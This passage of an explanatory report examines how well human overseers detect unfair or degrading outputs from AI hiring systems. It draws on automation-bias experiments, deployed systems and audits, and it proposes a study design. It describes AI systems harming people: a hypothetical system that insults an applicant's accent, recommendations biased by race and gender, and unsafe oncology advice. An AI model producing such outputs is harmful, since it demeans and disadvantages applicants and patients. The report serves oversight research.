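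The compliance officers are best placed to judge the comment, because they have training in fairness and can have the module stopped. They might know that a reference to accent can be evidence of ethnic discrimination, and that the comment would look very bad to a tribunal. But under the template they assess problems that others report, and decide whether they are problems of fairness. The 90 comments about accents would qualify. If the system jeered at all 1,000 applicants, an officer who followed the template literally could examine the comments, find no difference between groups and close the case.

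The bookkeeper's comment reaches the compliance officers only if the manager or the technician thinks it worth reporting. The company could change this by telling the manager to report insults, having the technician regularly review a sample of comments, and asking the compliance officers to also check whether an output presents anyone as worth less than other people.

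## How well overseers find unfair and degrading outputs

We cannot know from a job description whether the manager would report the comment about the bookkeeper's accent. In related research, people were tested on how they respond when a system gives them unfair advice about defendants, job applicants or borrowers. They often fail to correct it, for at least four possible reasons: they may rely too much on the system, have prejudices of their own, lack the time or authority to object, or see too few cases to notice a pattern. An employer needs to know which reason applies, because extra time will do little to change the decisions of a manager who dislikes foreign accents.

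### Pretrial risk scores

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) introduces the problem with an early experiment, published in 2019 by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen. They asked people recruited online to read the case files of criminal defendants and predict the risk of releasing each one before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. Because other participants worked without the score, the experiment isolates its influence, and the racial difference in that influence came from the participants.

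People do not always defer to such tools for long. Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A half-hour experiment would not detect such a change.

### Advice that favours one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. For each vacancy they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white and two non-white applicants had similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Applicants' names and their membership of student and heritage groups indicated their race. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable applicant had to choose either two white applicants and one non-white applicant, or one white applicant and two non-white applicants.

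The recommendations came from a simulated AI system. When moderately biased, it copied the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them. When severely biased, it recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other. The table shows the estimated results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
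|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, whichever race it favoured, and resisted severe bias only a little. Even those who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants when severely biased recommendations favoured applicants of other races.

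Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since participants treated the races equally when they had no advice. Their scores on a test of unconscious associations between race and status did not help predict their choices either. The experiment therefore isolates reliance on the system, but in an unusual setting. The four suitable applicants were about equally good, so each shortlist was defensible even when participants followed the advice, and the unfairness lay in the pattern across shortlists. Participants may have used the advice to break ties.

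A manager who has seen only ten shortlists would struggle to tell that a system favours white applicants 74% of the time. Seven of the ten might favour white applicants, but a fair system would produce seven or more about one time in six by chance. A technician with 1,000 shortlists could easily tell 74% from the 50% expected of a fair system.

Over-reliance also occurs when a case has a right answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's research on recruiters suggests that a better system can worsen this problem, because experienced recruiters put in less effort when the AI was good.

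### When overseers know the advice is unfair

Unlike Wilson and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission told participants that the system was biased. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the study.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. Adding up numbers for five minutes stood in for a job, and deciding how much borrowed money to return stood in for a loan. The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants, with advice from the fair version, the generic version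 or neither.

The professionals who received generic advice had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair advice. Without advice, professionals favoured women. The fair advice removed that preference, while the generic advice led professionals to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italians.

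The system's grades influenced participants only weakly. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was still enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

The researchers had also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, so they could separate prejudice from the effect of the advice. People who said they preferred a gender or nationality tended to choose it. Stated preferences affected choices by about the same amount with fair advice, generic advice or none, so having a system to override did not make the professionals discriminate more. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the Commission team behind the study, goes further than the data support when it reports that overseers largely ignored the advice,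 and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences.

The experiment shows less about detection, because participants already knew which system they had. They also had a financial reason to follow the unfair, generic version. Professionals earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and that version was more accurate (91.3% in hiring, against 84.5% for the fair version). Some may have noticed the discrimination but followed the system anyway to earn more. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The hiring manager might likewise recognise that a comment about an accent is unfair but leave it alone because the company mainly wants its vacancies filled.

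### Time and authority

Neither hiring experiment gave some participants more time or authority than others. Everyone in the American study had four minutes per vacancy, so the results cannot show whether eight minutes would have helped. Evidence about these causes comes mainly from systems in use, where several usually occur together.

Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who accepted a wrong category might have missed the error or seen it and kept quiet, and the office's records would look the same either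 way. Staff warnings about Robodebt show that detecting errors can achieve little on its own.

When overseers nearly always agree with a system, they may be deferring to it, or it may nearly always be right. External auditors found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the tool were right 95% of the time, an officer who made no mistakes would follow it about that often. To find out whether the police were deferring to it, the auditors would need to know what officers did in the cases it got wrong.

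### A case where review made hiring fairer

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, and they may use it or skip it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity.

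On vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the system's top candidates and 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the list. Recruiters then searched for more people themselves, which brought the overall ratio to 0.85. On vacancies where they searched only by hand, the ratio was 0.81.

The last comparison is weak because recruiters chose which lists to skip, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. Kaya and Bogers also measured selection against all available CVs, not only those of people qualified for each job, so a different mix of vacancies could change the ratio. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because both figures come from the same vacancies. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result, although someone trying to flatter the company would probably not have reported that its system was less fair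 than its staff.

Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could not count the women on a list and correct the balance. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention produced the improvement, because the group recruiters contacted was more balanced by gender than the group whose CVs they only opened. If so, a manager who listens to recordings might undo some of the harm from bad transcripts without noticing that the system treats non-native speakers unfairly.

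### What helps, and by how much

The clearest improvement in the Commission's study came from removing gender and nationality from the model. This eliminated the gender gap in the professionals' choices but reduced predictive accuracy in hiring by about seven percentage points. The interview company could not remove accents in the same way because an accent is part of the recording.

The gains from training overseers are less certain. Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment took the test of unconscious associations before screening applicants instead of afterwards. For well-paid jobs, the chance of favouring Black or Hispanic applicants rose by about 13%. But no single comparison was statistically significant, and for low-paid jobs, taking the test first worked against Asian applicants. These results justify a larger trial, but are too weak to justify funding training.

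Explanations of an AI system's recommendations can help overseers or mislead them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations on simulated parole decisions and found that they made the decisions fairer. The researchers invented the recommendations and explanations to control the bias, and they caution that a real system might be more or less persuasive. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple, easily understood explanations made wrong recommendations about antidepressants more harmful, because the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. An explanation of the bookkeeper's low score that cited "unclear answers" could similarly reassure a manager who should have checked the transcript.

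Other measures have a plausible rationale but less evidence about their size:

- Overseers can record their own judgement before they see the system's, as some radiologists do.
- Training can include examples of the system failing, which research suggests reduces automation bias.
- Airport scanners sometimes project fictional weapons into X-ray images and immediately tell staff whether they caught them, which keeps attention up when real threats are rare.
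- A second person can check the same output, preferably without knowing the first person's verdict.

It is easy to overestimate the value of a second checker. One manager might catch 40 of 50 badly wrong scores (80%) and wrongly suspect 95 of 950 sound ones (10%). If a second, equally good manager works independently and the company follows up every report by either, it will catch 48 errors, but false alarms will rise to about 180. If both managers regard foreign accents as a sign of low ability, however, their mistakes will coincide, and the company will pay a second manager without catching the cases the first one missed.

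Checking only a sample takes less work but can miss rare faults. If five of the company's 1,000 comments are degrading and the technician reads 100 at random, the sample has a nearly 60% chance of containing none of the five. The technician could improve the odds by reading more comments about applicants with low transcription confidence.

### Is oversight a false assurance?

Ben Green uses the experimental findings to argue against laws that rely on overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first published in 2021, he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do damage by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame from the agencies and vendors who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm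 at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it.

The EDPS makes a similar argument in its 2025 list of twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. One is that a system will hand over to a human when it meets an unusual case. The hiring system would do this only if somebody had designed it to stop when a transcript made no sense. Another is that people can make up for a system's defects. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the recommendations.

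The EDPS's conclusion, unlike Green's, is mainly practical. The EDPS wants organisations to treat oversight as one safeguard among several, and draws on Johann Laux's proposal for *institutionalised distrust*. Laux accepts that overseers can be biased or incompetent and designs institutions on that basis, much as democracies limit officials' power without assuming that every official is corrupt. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate their overseers, involve several people in decisions and keep each body's mandate narrow. They would also have to test their oversight and publish the results, and affected people could challenge them in court.

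This answers Green's complaint about scapegoats fairly well, because responsibility no longer rests on one manager. It answers his complaint about ability less well, because five rotating managers who each see only a few shortlists will still miss a pattern that appears only in the totals.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum favour testing whether oversight works. A company could have its overseers monitor a system for a set period, count how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override, and compare different interfaces or working conditions. They admit that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after updates or staff changes. To limit the cost, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only where the checklist gives unclear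 results. They warn that without testable standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that fairness makes testing harder because the provider and the employer may disagree about the right answer. Suppose the provider designs its system for equal error rates, but the employer wants equal selection rates. A manager who overrides scores to equalize selection rates will appear to be introducing errors by the provider's standard. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can show that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what the decision would have been otherwise, and they think a court would have to rely on expert testimony for now.

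Green and Laux reach different conclusions, but both want evidence that oversight works, and Laux would make organisations publish it. They differ over what to do until that evidence exists. Green thinks the agency should not use the system yet. A defender of oversight could reply that the existing human process is also untested and may be worse, as the hurried manager is in the hiring case. That reply is reasonable when an employer has compared the two, but few of the arrangements the EDPS describes seem to have begun with a comparison. Until an employer makes one, the presence of an overseer is poor evidence that a system is safe.

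### Faults that users find

Users sometimes find what the official overseers missed, as Jacky Alciné did with Google Photos. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic previews of large pictures seemed to favour white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other, then swapping the positions. Twitter's later analysis found a difference of about four percentage points in favour of white people, smaller than the most striking examples had suggested. The company stopped cropping most pictures automatically. Hong Shen and colleagues call this kind of collective testing by users "everyday algorithm auditing".

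Users were valuable in this episode because they thought of a test that mattered to them and that many people could repeat. But striking examples spread more widely than dull ones, so estimating the size of the disparity took a systematic analysis.

WeAudit, a project led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to make user audits more orderly by helping people compare an image generator's responses to different prompts, discuss what they notice and write reports that developers can act on. For example, a user could compare pictures of "an accountant" and "an accountant with a foreign accent" and ask others whether the difference is demeaning. After a three-week study with users and interviews with practitioners, the researchers reported that WeAudit helped users notice and explain possible harms. A study like this has no agreed list of all the harmful images, so it cannot show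 what share the users missed.

User audits suit public products much better than hiring systems. The bookkeeper cannot compare the comment about her with comments about other people, and she may not know it exists. Her employer could let applicants see their own files and give them a simple way to report comments. If a trade union or campaign group collected these reports, other applicants with the same accent could then recognise a pattern. But each applicant would still have to read the insult before reporting it, and they would be doing unpaid work to find faults in a system that the company profits from.

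### An experiment on degrading comments

Green and Chen, Wilson and colleagues, and the Commission's researchers all tested unequal decisions about people rather than insults to them, so their findings may not apply to degrading outputs. A hiring manager can see a degrading comment in a single file, without totals, but recognising it may take cultural knowledge that spotting a garbled transcript does not. Studies in which raters judge offensive posts are more similar, but those raters know they are looking for offence, while a hiring manager is busy filling jobs.

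A suitable experiment would show hiring managers 60 invented applicants, each with a recording, a transcript, a score and a comment. Ten of the comments would be degrading, according to an answer key written with help from people who have the relevant accents. Five of those comments would accompany correct scores and five would accompany wrong ones. If all ten accompanied wrong scores, a manager who reported only wrong scores would seem to recognise degrading comments.

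The other 50 comments would have to include some that are harsh but respectful, such as "Failed most of the arithmetic questions." Otherwise, a manager could score well by reporting every negative comment. The degrading comments should also vary. Some would mock openly, some would use a polite phrase such as "copes so bravely with English", and some would insult an individual for a trait unrelated to any group.

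The researchers would randomly divide the managers into three groups. The first would be told, in the AI Act's terms, to look for anomalies and unexpected performance. The second would also get a short definition of degrading comments, and the third would get the definition with examples and reasons from the people who wrote the key. With 150 managers in each group, a difference of ten percentage points between average hit rates would show up clearly even if individual managers varied widely. Half of each group would have twice as long per file, to measure the effect of time, which the earlier hiring experiments left out.

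Managers would explain each report in a sentence and decide what to do about the applicant and the comment. The explanations would show whether managers understand what is wrong with the comments they report. For example, a manager might report "Heavy accent, probably not capable of complex work" as an audio problem and miss the insult. The decisions would show whether managers who recognise an insult remove it, and whether those who miss it then think less of the applicant.

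If managers in the first group caught most of the wrong scores but few of the degrading comments that accompanied correct scores, the general instructions would be inadequate for finding degrading comments. If the definition led managers to catch more degrading comments but also to raise more false alarms, it would mainly have made them more suspicious. If they caught more without raising more false alarms, they would have learned to tell a degrading comment from a merely unfavourable one.
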